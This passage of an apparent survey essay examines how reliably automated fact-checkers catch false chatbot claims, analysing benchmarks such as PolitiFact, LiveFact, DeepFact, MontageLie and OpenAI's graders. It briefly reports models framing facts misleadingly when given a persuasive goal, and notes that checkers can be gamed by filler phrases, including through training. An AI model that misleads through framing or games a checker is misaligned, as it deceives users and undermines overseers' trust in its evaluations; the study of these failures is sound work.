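| Passages chosen by annotators | 87% | 71% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the bottleneck. The table supports this, but it probably exaggerates the harm from a bad search. Opus 4.8 may have seen the journalists' published verdicts in training, which would raise the score it gets without evidence. When the passages are irrelevant, "not enough evidence" is often the sensible answer, but it is scored as an error whenever the claim has a definite label. Usmanova and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were of this kind. If most were, the bad search mainly caused false rejections and let few falsehoods through.

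A general-purpose chatbot discusses biomedicine, the climate and politics, so an enforcer would have to measure the error rates separately for each subject.

### Search and ready-made verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested the kinds of help a checker might receive. They ran 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated since 2007. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information". The table gives macro-F1 over the six ratings.

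| Model | No help | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |

Reasoning made little difference. The reasoning models that beat their non-reasoning counterparts did so by 0.06 on average, and one did worse. Web search helped the GPT models greatly but did not help the Gemini models, partly because the GPT models often found the published answer. With search, 46% of GPT-4o's responses linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim, while the Gemini models almost never cited a page.

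The summaries helped most but also made the task much easier. Each one condensed a PolitiFact article and ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The system supplied six summaries per claim, and the right one was among them 98% of the time. The high scores therefore measure how well a model can find a known verdict and copy it. This ability is useful for recurring rumours, but most claims in a chatbot's answer have no fact-checking article about them.

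GPT-4o's results with both kinds of help show how close a checker can come to the strict limits when it is given the answer. If an enforcer accepts every claim that the model rates "true" or "mostly true", the published precision and recall imply that it would accept at most about 1.2% of the 3,681 claims that PolitiFact rated "mostly false" or worse. It would reject at most about 4.4% of the 1,549 that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true". The strict limits for 20-claim answers are about 0.9% and 0.5%, respectively.

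This calculation leaves out 907 claims that PolitiFact rated "half true", meaning partly accurate but missing important details or context. Many of these would pass under the narrow standard of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues prefer, but a broader rule would block them. An enforcer has to reduce PolitiFact's six ratings to two, and both error rates depend on how it classifies the half-true claims.

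Checkers also score lower on the six-point scale than they would under a truthfulness rule, since confusing "false" with "pants on fire" counts as an error but would not change what gets blocked. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the rating.

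### Undue caution

More recent models may err mainly by not giving a definite verdict. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 737 news events of November 2025. Unlike the other tests in this section, it uses claims written by a model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 real, fake and ambiguous claims about the events, and human annotators checked and corrected them. The evidence is the titles, sources and dates of web pages published up to a cut-off, which is three days before the headline, the same day, or three days after. A claim counts as ambiguous if the evidence available by the cut-off cannot settle it.

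With evidence up to the day of the headline, 1,390 claims were fake. GPT-5.2 gave these answers:

| Answer to a fake claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,157 | 83.24% |
| Ambiguous | 147 | 10.58% |
| Nothing | 83 | 5.97% |
| Real | 3 | 0.22% |

Xu and colleagues count the ambiguous and empty answers together as errors due to caution, at a combined rate of 16.55%. They attribute the empty answers to safety filters triggered by sensitive political and military topics. A cap on response length might also explain some of them, because several other models in the test reached the cap while still reasoning and never gave a verdict.

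If the enforcer blocks everything the model does not label as real, the false accept rate is 0.22%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.6%, which meets the strict limit. However, o4-mini was told to invent details that contradicted or went beyond the evidence, and such falsehoods may be easier to spot than a chatbot's accidental mistakes.

The breakdown also covers only fake claims, so it doesn't measure how many true claims GPT-5.2 would block. The model's overall accuracy at the same cut-off was 76.25%, which implies that it gave a wrong answer or none on about 27% of the real and ambiguous claims, so the false reject rate could be high. Some of those errors could also be ambiguous claims that the model called real, and accepting them would break a rule against unsupported claims.

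### How to count "not enough evidence"

An enforcer's choice to deliver or block undecided claims changes both error rates. Suppose the checker accepts a share a of false claims and leaves a share u undecided. Among true claims, it rejects a share b and leaves a share v undecided. The error rates are then:

| Undecided claims | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | a | b + v |
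| Delivered | a + u | b |

For GPT-5.2 on LiveFact, a is 0.22% and u is 16.55%, if empty answers count as undecided. The false accept rate is 0.22% if the enforcer blocks undecided claims and 16.8% if it delivers them. A published false accept rate means little if readers can't tell from the paper whether it counts undecided claims as accepted.

A rule against unsupported claims requires blocking undecided claims, because by definition the checker found no adequate support for them. Under a rule against false claims, both blocking and allowing undecided claims will sometimes be wrong. Of the 87 FEVER claims that volunteers moved out of "not enough info", 44 turned out to be supported and 43 refuted.

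Some undecided claims are very likely false. FEVER's annotators were told to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" even if Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because she could hold both citizenships. An enforcer that delivers undecided claims would deliver this one.

Blocking answers that contain undecided claims is safer, but it can block many long answers that are entirely true. If a checker makes no other mistakes but leaves 5% of true claims undecided, only 36% of entirely true 20-claim answers pass (0.95^20). One compromise is to deliver an undecided claim with a warning that it could not be confirmed. The rule against negligent falsehoods allows this, since it permits doubtful statements if the wording conveys the doubt. But to apply that rule properly, the checker would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be false, and the label "not enough evidence" covers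 everything from probably true to almost certainly false.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count claims with no definite answer, which make up a third of FEVER's test claims and 36% of LiveFact's claims on the day of the headline. Accepting one of them is a false accept if the rule forbids unsupported claims. If the rule forbids false claims, they belong in neither error rate, because nobody knows whether they are true, and the evaluator should report separately how many the checker accepted.

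Ordinary accuracy makes none of these distinctions. It penalises a checker as much for calling a refuted claim undecided as for calling it supported, which is the most serious mistake, even though an enforcer might block undecided claims as well as refuted ones. If researchers published the full table of verdicts against labels, an enforcer could calculate the error rates for its own rule.

Checkers are also bad at detecting when evidence is missing. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, SANCTUARY's F1 on AVeriTeC was 0.83 for refuted claims and 0.73 for supported ones, but only 0.19 for "not enough evidence". DeVerna and colleagues found that models often gave a rating even when the search missed the relevant summary. An enforcer that relies on a checker to flag its own uncertainty would miss many cases that the checker should flag.

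### From doubted claims to model statements

Journalists check claims that someone has reason to doubt. PolitiFact rated 60% of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample "mostly false" or worse, and 78% of the test claims in the 2026 image competition were refuted. Only about 5% of the claims from a good chatbot in 2025 were wrong. This difference in prevalence changes the residual error even if the checker's error rates stay the same, and there are reasons to expect those rates to change too.

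Model statements could be easier to check than political claims. Journalists pick claims that people argue about, and the right verdict often depends on what the speaker left out. Most claims in a chatbot's answer are plainer, such as a date or a place of birth, and a single web page may be enough to check them. If so, the error rates on political claims overstate those on model outputs.

On the other hand, a famous falsehood has usually been written about already. GPT-4o with search could often link to an article about the exact claim it was checking, but nobody writes an article to correct a date that a chatbot invented for one user. The wording of a human claim can also help a checker judge it, as the success of the word-based classifier suggests, whereas a chatbot tends to state its errors in the same tone as its facts. A checker built on a model similar to the chatbot's may share the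 misconception that caused the error.

The evidence from model outputs supports the more cautious view. In *Factcheck-Bench*, which used ChatGPT's answers, even the best checker made far more errors than a strict rule allows. The retrieved passages often did not confirm true claims on specialist or local subjects, so plain facts are easy to check only when a search engine can find a written source for them.

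A fair comparison would use the same checker, search engine and annotators for claims that people have doubted and chatbot claims about the same subjects. An easier experiment would repeat the PolitiFact test with all fact-checking sites removed from the search results. GPT-4o's score would probably fall from 0.76 towards the 0.26 it reached without search, and the drop would show how much of its score came from looking up fact-checkers' published verdicts.

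## Tests with planted errors and re-examined labels

Every error rate so far depends on the reference labels, and wrong labels can make a good checker look bad. Researchers can find out how much this matters by re-examining the labels of existing tests. They can also plant errors in a text, so that they know the right verdict in advance. Studies of both kinds show that human labels are often wrong and that good checkers are better than their published scores suggest. But on long research reports, the best checker still accepts nearly one unsupported sentence in five.

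### Wrong and ambiguous labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover (claims that require combining several documents) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex formats). They first discarded statements too vague to check, about 42% of the original material, and balanced the rest between supported and unsupported statements.

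Reading one example took an annotator about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to find labels that might be wrong. Four models judged every example, and in about 40% of cases at least one disagreed with the human label. Another model then assessed the reasoning behind each disputed verdict for completeness, coherence and soundness. Two of the researchers read the 344 cases in which the reasoning passed all three tests.

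| Result of the human review | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The models were therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of the disputes that people reviewed. In their first round, the human readers gave matching answers on just 52.4% of the examples.

The researchers sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause of doubt.

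| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document does not |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offence; the statement says it apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol; the statement calls the sound the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000 |
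| Other | 2.5% | |

The tweet came from the bookmaker Paddy Power, which had joked about police violence in the United States and then deleted the post. Readers can disagree about whether "no offence was meant" is an apology, and no further evidence would settle it. An enforcer would need a policy for such cases, because they are far more common than the errors a strict rule allows.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, since they filtered and balanced the examples first. Older tests also had labelling errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called TRUE, whose creators looked at 80 examples that all three of their best checkers had got wrong and found that the annotation was at fault in 35 of them.

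### How wrong labels distort the error rates

Most of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The sample began with about 870 examples of each kind and ended with 897 supported and 693 unsupported. The supported group grew even though it lost some ambiguous examples, so at least 70 or so of the corrections must have added to it. A perfect checker would have accepted all of those examples, so under the old labels its false accept rate would have appeared to be at least 8%, about nine times the 0.86% limit for a strict rule on 20-claim answers.

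The problem is worst for AggreFact-CNN, the set of news summaries. The sample included 47 summaries labelled unsupported, and the review changed at least 15 of those labels to "supported". If the rest of the dataset is similar, a perfect checker would accept about a third of the summaries labelled unsupported. On this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 71% of them and GauntletScore accepted 42%, so wrong labels probably explain a good part of both figures.

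Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every checker's score and changed how some checkers ranked. The scores below are macro-F1 over the two verdicts.

| Checker | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 |

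The separate F1 scores for MiniCheck imply that it accepted about 15% of unsupported claims and rejected about 22% of supported ones on the corrected set. Godbole and Jia's figures for what appears to be the same model were 30.6% and 16.0%. Some of the difference comes from the added datasets and the removal of vague statements, but the halving of the false accept rate suggests that the older tests overstated how often the checker accepts unsupported claims.

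A weak checker makes many errors even when scored against corrected labels. *SEVA* (2026) reports both error rates for a checking agent on the same corrected examples. After reinforcement learning, the agent still accepted 25.4% of unsupported claims and rejected 35.9% of supported ones.

The review may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Nobody re-examined the 1,405 examples on which the models agreed with the label or gave unconvincing reasons for disputing it, so mistakes shared by the models and the labels went uncounted, as in SAFE's validation. The researchers excluded the four models that had flagged the labels from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may share their tendencies.

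The same selection helps explain why o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous examples while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. In addition, a capable model argued persuasively against the label of every example in the set, so any model that reasons the same way will score badly against the original labels.

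### Specialists and hidden errors

Annotators can check a short claim against a page or two of text. Checking a research report is much harder because a single sentence may depend on several scientific papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists can check such reports.

The participants were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published in their field, wrote six research questions about it, and picked the three AI-written reports they felt most confident checking. The students then judged about 40 claims per report. They knew their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

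The hidden test consisted of 143 claims with known answers. The researchers had confirmed that 23 were true and planted errors in the other 120, modelled on real mistakes by research agents. In one claim, they swapped two studies' authors. In another, they changed "about one" antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor.

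The specialists were highly confident in their verdicts but judged only 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes can have been rejections of true claims, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, a false accept rate of 28% to 47%.

The students' workload probably contributed. Some claims took hours to check, and in a pilot study Huang and colleagues saw annotators' attention decline over long sessions. A certifier would face the same conditions, since certification needs thousands of labels. However, the result rests on few people, apparently only five specialists, since the final test had 15 reports at three per person.

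### Improving labels by auditing AI verdicts

The researchers then had the specialists review AI checkers' verdicts in three rounds, each with a stronger checker. When a checker disagreed with the current label, a specialist compared the checker's evidence with the existing justification and decided whether to change the label. The specialists did not know how good each checker was.

| Round | AI checker under review | Known-answer claims labelled correctly |
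|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the published breakdown of the first round, the specialists and the checker disagreed on 63 of the 143 claims, and the specialists reached the correct final verdict on 51 of those. They adopted the checker's verdict in 32 cases where it was right and rejected it in 19 where it was wrong. Both were initially wrong on 16 other claims, and the review corrected none of them.

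Human and AI errors were almost independent in this round. The checker was wrong on 29% of the claims the specialists got wrong and 26% of those they got right. By contrast, the false accepts of GPT-6 Astra and Jev were correlated at about 0.6 in the tests with a supplied document. A human reviewer may therefore catch more of a checker's errors than a second AI checker would, although the evidence comes from 143 claims, most of them with planted errors.

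Building the whole benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, the 7,000 labels needed for the 99% target would take roughly 3,000 hours. The reviews took less effort than the first, unaided round, which accounted for about two-thirds of the effort on the test claims.

Huang and colleagues also used AI agents as reviewers. In every pairing, the verdicts on the known-answer claims were more accurate after review than before. The researchers plan to use AI reviewers for most future updates and to hold a new expert review once more than 5% of the labels have changed. This would save money, but mistakes shared by the checker and the AI reviewer would be less likely to be found.

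### Error rates on research reports

The final test contains 621 sentences, including the 143 with known answers. A sentence counts as unsupported if the evidence contradicts any part of it or leaves any part unsettled. Huang and colleagues publish accuracy, precision and recall but not the two error rates, so the rates in the next table are calculated from those figures.

| Checker | False accept rate | False reject rate | Cost per sentence |
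|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 18–20% | 59% | negligible |
| VeriScore | 21–23% | 63% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 35–39% | 49% | negligible |
| FIRE | 37–41% | 42% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher (Deep) | 71–78% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 21–23% | 12% | $1.16 |
| The same, ten claims at a time | 39–43% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 18–20% | 8% | not given |

The false accept rates are ranges because the paper's figures imply two different label counts. The paper describes 120 planted errors and counts 27.0% of the other 501 sentences as unsupported. That gives about 366 supported and 255 unsupported sentences, which produces the lower rates. The published accuracies better fit about 380 supported and 241 unsupported, which produces the higher rates. The difference may arise because the specialists still misjudged 13 known-answer claims after the last round.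 If those were planted errors that kept the label "supported", the split would be 379 and 242.

SAFE and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 accept about the same share of unsupported sentences, but DeepFact-Eval, the newer system, rejects far fewer supported ones. SAFE reads only search snippets, and a single passage rarely states a scientific claim outright. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, retrieves full documents, and asks follow-up questions about details that a summary would leave out.

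The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE and the other older systems. They judge single facts, and for this test the researchers rejected a sentence if a checker rejected any fact in it. A 25% false reject rate per fact would produce a 58% false reject rate for sentences with three facts. The 59% for SAFE is therefore not comparable with rates measured on single claims.

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, makes the opposite mistake. It tends to accept a sentence if it finds sources on the same topic, so it rarely blocks supported sentences but lets through about three-quarters of unsupported ones. Its accuracy is still 69.1%, higher than any snippet-based system's. A larger search budget did not help.

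Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much false accepts increase when claims are checked more cheaply. When DeepFact-Eval judges ten related claims together, its cost falls by more than 80%, while its accuracy falls only from 83.4% to 76.3%. Huang and colleagues call the loss in quality minor, and it may be for ranking models, but nearly all of it consists of false accepts, whose rate almost doubles.

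None of these systems could enforce a strict rule. Even the best system's false accept rate is more than 20 times the limit for 20-claim answers, and a research report can contain hundreds of claims. If errors were independent, a report of 100 fully supported sentences would pass DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 about 0.02% of the time.

Two of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes show how unsupported sentences get through. It accepted a sentence saying that several sets of test questions require multiple steps of reasoning, because it confirmed the main point and overlooked that one set, Natural Questions, generally does not. It also accepted a statement about a proposed method because a later paper described the method the same way. DeepFact-Eval read that paper accurately, but the paper was wrong about its own source.

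### Planted errors, revised labels and shared mistakes

Almost half of the unsupported sentences in this test contain planted errors, and the paper does not give separate error rates for planted and natural ones. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 accepted about 46 of 255 unsupported sentences. If 6 of those were among the 120 planted errors, the other 40 were among the 135 natural ones, a rate of 30%. If 36 were planted, the rate on natural errors was 7%. An enforcer would care about the natural errors, but the published figures are consistent with either rate.

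The researchers also scored DeepFact-Eval against labels it had helped to produce. In the last round, the specialists reconsidered 182 of the 621 sentences, presumably those where the GPT-5 version's verdict differed from the current label. If so, its verdicts matched only 71% of the labels before the round, compared with 87% afterwards. Part of the rise could come from the final scoring, which merges contradicted and unsettled sentences into one class. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose in the same round, so many of the label changes were real improvements. But verdicts from SAFE, VeriScore and the other outside systems were never used to challenge the labels, so the comparison favours DeepFact-Eval.

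The reviews also covered only disputes, so any mistake that the specialist and all three checkers shared stayed in the labels. Among the known-answer claims, 9.1% of the labels were still wrong at the end. If the other labels are equally unreliable, about 57 of the 621 are wrong, which is far too many to measure a false accept rate of 1%.

The researchers chose important claims and claims that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful, so the test sentences are not typical of research reports either. The 27% unsupported rate among ordinary sentences is therefore probably higher than the rate across a whole report.

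### Relabelling other benchmarks

Huang and colleagues next ran DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks and re-examined the claims on which it disagreed with the labels.

| Benchmark | Claims tested | Disagreements | Result of re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12, the cited abstract did not establish the label; experts could settle 10 of the others and sided with the checker in 4 |
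| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable; experts re-judged 30 of the others and sided with the checker in 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 to doubtful labels or wording |

SciFact labelled as "true" the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, based on a study that found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. The same study estimated that carriers of a rare mutation had about twice the normal risk, though with a wide margin of error, and other research treats the gene as a risk factor. The label wrongly extended a finding about common variants to the whole gene. Other disputes came from vague wording. The Factcheck-Bench claim that "Lawson was first established in 1975" is true of the Japanese company but false for the American shop where the brand began.

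After the SciFact review, the researchers raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The new estimate is generous because it counts all 12 cases of mismatched evidence as successes for the checker, although an abstract that fails to prove one verdict does not prove the opposite. It also assumes the checker was right in 40% of the cases that experts could not settle. Counting only the four disputes that experts decided in the checker's favour gives an accuracy of 86.7%.

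The ExpertQA result is stronger evidence, because the experts saw neither the old label nor the checker's verdict. However, those labels record whether a statement is correct, whereas LLM-AggreFact uses the same material to test whether a document supports a statement, so they do not directly explain why checkers do so badly on ExpertQA in that benchmark. The review by Seo and colleagues is more relevant to that question. Of 50 ExpertQA statements labelled unsupported, only 29 still had that label after the reviewers corrected errors and removed ambiguous cases.

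The doubts about Factcheck-Bench affect the error rates given earlier for ChatGPT's answers. If about 16% of the labels are doubtful, as in this sample, some of the checkers' apparent errors were probably correct verdicts. However, the researchers judged the disputed labels themselves and did not re-examine the 164 claims on which DeepFact-Eval agreed with the label. The review can therefore show that some of the old labels are wrong, but not what the checker's true error rates are.

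### Answers with increasing amounts of error

Planted errors can also show whether a scoring method responds to how wrong an answer is. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers. A language model paraphrased each reference answer and then added errors in four steps. In an answer about American independence, it first changed the Declaration's date from July 4 to August 5, 1776. It then changed the year to 1781, the federal holiday to an unofficial event, and finally British rule to Spanish rule.

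The researchers tested two ways of scoring the answers. In one, a language model read the whole answer alongside the reference and gave it a mark from 1 to 5. In the other, software split both texts into claims and compared the claims. The table shows how well each method ranked the five versions, with a value of 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer judges, six open models | 0.70–0.86 |
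| Claim splitting with GPT-4o mini | 0.95 |
| Claim splitting with an open model and a small classifier | 0.94–0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.86 as a judge and 0.94 as a claim splitter, so the advantage of claim splitting does not come only from using different models. The five-point scale may explain some of it, since a judge that gives two versions the same mark cannot rank them.

A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a scorer catches individual errors. Each version keeps the errors of the one before and adds more, so a scorer that missed half of all errors could still rank the versions correctly. The test also supplied the right answer, so no method had to search for evidence.

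Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Two evaluators compared the model's errors with errors an expert had written for 20 of the questions, and in most cases had no clear preference. But their agreement with each other was barely above chance. The researchers also cite earlier work that found systematic differences between errors written by models and by people.

The study also does not test whether a model could raise its score without becoming more accurate. Gharsallah and colleagues cite evidence that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise scores from MiniCheck and similar classifiers. A developer whose product had to pass such a checker could exploit this, deliberately or through training.

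The best result on claims known to be wrong comes from a much narrower task, checking financial claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin that takes figures from companies' official filings and passes the claim to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92.

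With 95% confidence, VeriFin's false accept rate on such claims is below 0.5%, which meets the strict limit for 20-claim answers. The result covers only incorrect claims, so it does not show how many correct ones the system would block. It also depends on having an authoritative record and a claim that arithmetic can settle, and few statements in a chatbot's answer meet these conditions.

### Misleading answers made of true statements

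Even a perfect checker of single claims would miss answers that mislead with true statements. Splitting a text into claims may lose what the text suggested as a whole, and *SoK* found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves even its truth.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test of this weakness. The researchers started with 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with an accurate summary. A language model split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote a smooth new account in the shuffled order. In their example, a man is violent, he and a woman break up, and she later goes out with someone else. The misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

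The shuffling came in four strengths. In the weakest, 5% to 15% of event pairs were in the wrong order, which for ten events means three to six of the 45 pairs. Annotators who read a sample agreed that nearly all the shuffled versions changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

The measure of success is the chance that a checker scores a true account higher than a misleading one, which is 50% for random guessing.

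| Checker | All levels | Weakest shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore, which checks each fact separately, did no better than chance at distinguishing true accounts from misleading ones. It gave both high scores because almost every fact in them was correct.

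DoveScore is the researchers' attempt at a remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source. The score is

αEO + (1 − α)D,

where α is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and of descriptions that are correct, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. For an account with eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but with a quarter of the event pairs reversed, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 0.8. FActScore would give the same account 1.0. In practice, DoveScore was only about one point better than the same model reading the whole text, and slightly worse when the shuffling was weakest.

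These figures come from fiction and from small or older models, and a frontier model of late 2026 would probably do better when reading the whole text. It is also debatable whether such accounts comply with a truthfulness rule. An enforcer could treat an implied order of events as a claim and judge it false, but the extractor would then have to write down claims that the text never states.

A newer test suggests that models mislead in subtler ways when given a goal that misleading could serve. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.4, on 160 scenarios. Each scenario gave six facts about a product, policy or other decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment. None of the instructions asked for deception.

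The models rarely left out unfavourable facts. GPT-5.4's balance between favourable and unfavourable facts did not change, and the largest shift, in Llama 3.1 8B, was equivalent to about one fact in every ten or eleven summaries. Wording changed much more. A typical change would be to call a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". When the models were given a goal, the share of facts presented favourably rose by the equivalent of one in five for GPT-5.4 and three in ten for DeepSeek V4 in its reasoning mode. All twelve models also tended to put favourable facts earlier.

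A checker that compares claims with evidence would accept such a summary because the figure is right. Omissions like those in the supplement seller example may be less common than this kind of framing, though a model with only six facts has little need to leave any out. The study measured changes in the text, using a language model to judge the wording, and did not test whether those changes affected readers' decisions.

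An enforcer could add a check based on the method of Giannouris and colleagues, which compares a model's answer with the same model's neutral answer to the same question. This check would not require a reference standard for fair emphasis. The enforcer would need access to the model without the operator's instructions, and would have to decide how large a shift in wording counts as a violation.

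## What checkers in everyday use show

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the questions or claims. Developers and social media companies also run checkers on what people actually ask and post, which shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when it could not search the web. In ChatGPT-style conversations with web access, OpenAI's checker found only 4.5% of the model's claims incorrect. That lower figure depends on the checker's accuracy, because ordinary conversations have no answer key like SimpleQA's.

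### OpenAI's grader

The checker, which OpenAI calls a grader, is a language model with web access. It extracts the claims from each response and marks major and minor errors. OpenAI's chart gives the results for four models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
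| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made about one incorrect claim for every three responses, but only one response in 21 contained a major error. Most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. Their verdicts matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since even the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed many planted errors. But OpenAI does not report how many disagreements the grader got right. If the grader was wrong in one in five of them, it misjudged 5% of the claims in the sample, which is more than the 4.5% it marked as incorrect in gpt-5-thinking's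 answers.

The validation sample probably contained far more errors than those answers do. If the grader had flagged only 4.5% of the sample, its flags could explain at most 4.5 points of the 25% disagreement, and people would have to have rejected over 20% of the claims it accepted. For OpenAI's conclusion to hold, most of the errors people reported would have to be mistaken. A sample with more errors is a simpler explanation, but then the 75% agreement would be weak evidence of how the grader performs when errors are rare. The validation also leaves out any false claim that the grader failed to extract.

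### A sound ranking and an uncertain rate

The next table shows which true error rates would produce OpenAI's published figures of 4.5% and 12.9%, given different assumptions about the grader.

| Grader's false accept rate | Grader's false reject rate | True error rate, gpt-5-thinking | True error rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
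| 20% | 4% | 0.7% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o does worse than gpt-5-thinking in every row, so the ranking doesn't change. But gpt-5-thinking's true error rate could be from 0.7% to 9%. If the grader wrongly rejected 4.5% of true claims, it would produce the published figure even if the model never made a mistake. Most of the checkers tested on long answers rejected true claims at least that often.

Ranking two models by a grader's scores assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both. If the newer model's remaining errors are harder to find, that model will look better than it is.

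OpenAI ran a second test on public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader. One instance of o3 listed the claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances, with web access, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. OpenAI published the grading prompts, so outsiders can repeat the method. However, checking ten claims at a time nearly doubled the false accept rate of another checker, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1. In OpenAI's test, o3 also graded its own answers, and if it overlooked its own mistakes, gpt-5-thinking's real improvement over o3 was larger than reported.

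### Later system cards

In December 2025, OpenAI used the same kind of grader for GPT-5.2. According to the website Aigazine, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were marked incorrect in the new chart, and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. Four months earlier, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate of incorrect claims had fallen while the rate of responses with a major error had risen. OpenAI may have changed the model, the prompts or the grader, but the card gives no reason for the difference.

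In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI warned that the models used to detect errors "may make errors themselves". According to the model's system card, staff investigated apparent failures in two safety tests, one for jailbreaks and one for images related to self-harm, and traced some of them to mistakes by the grader. The card doesn't describe a similar investigation for factual errors.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI then moved to harder prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged errors. The newsletter karozieminski reports that individual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than GPT-5.4's, but responses were only 3% less likely to contain any error, because GPT-5.5 included more facts in each answer. A rule that applies to whole answers would show little of the improvement in individual claims.

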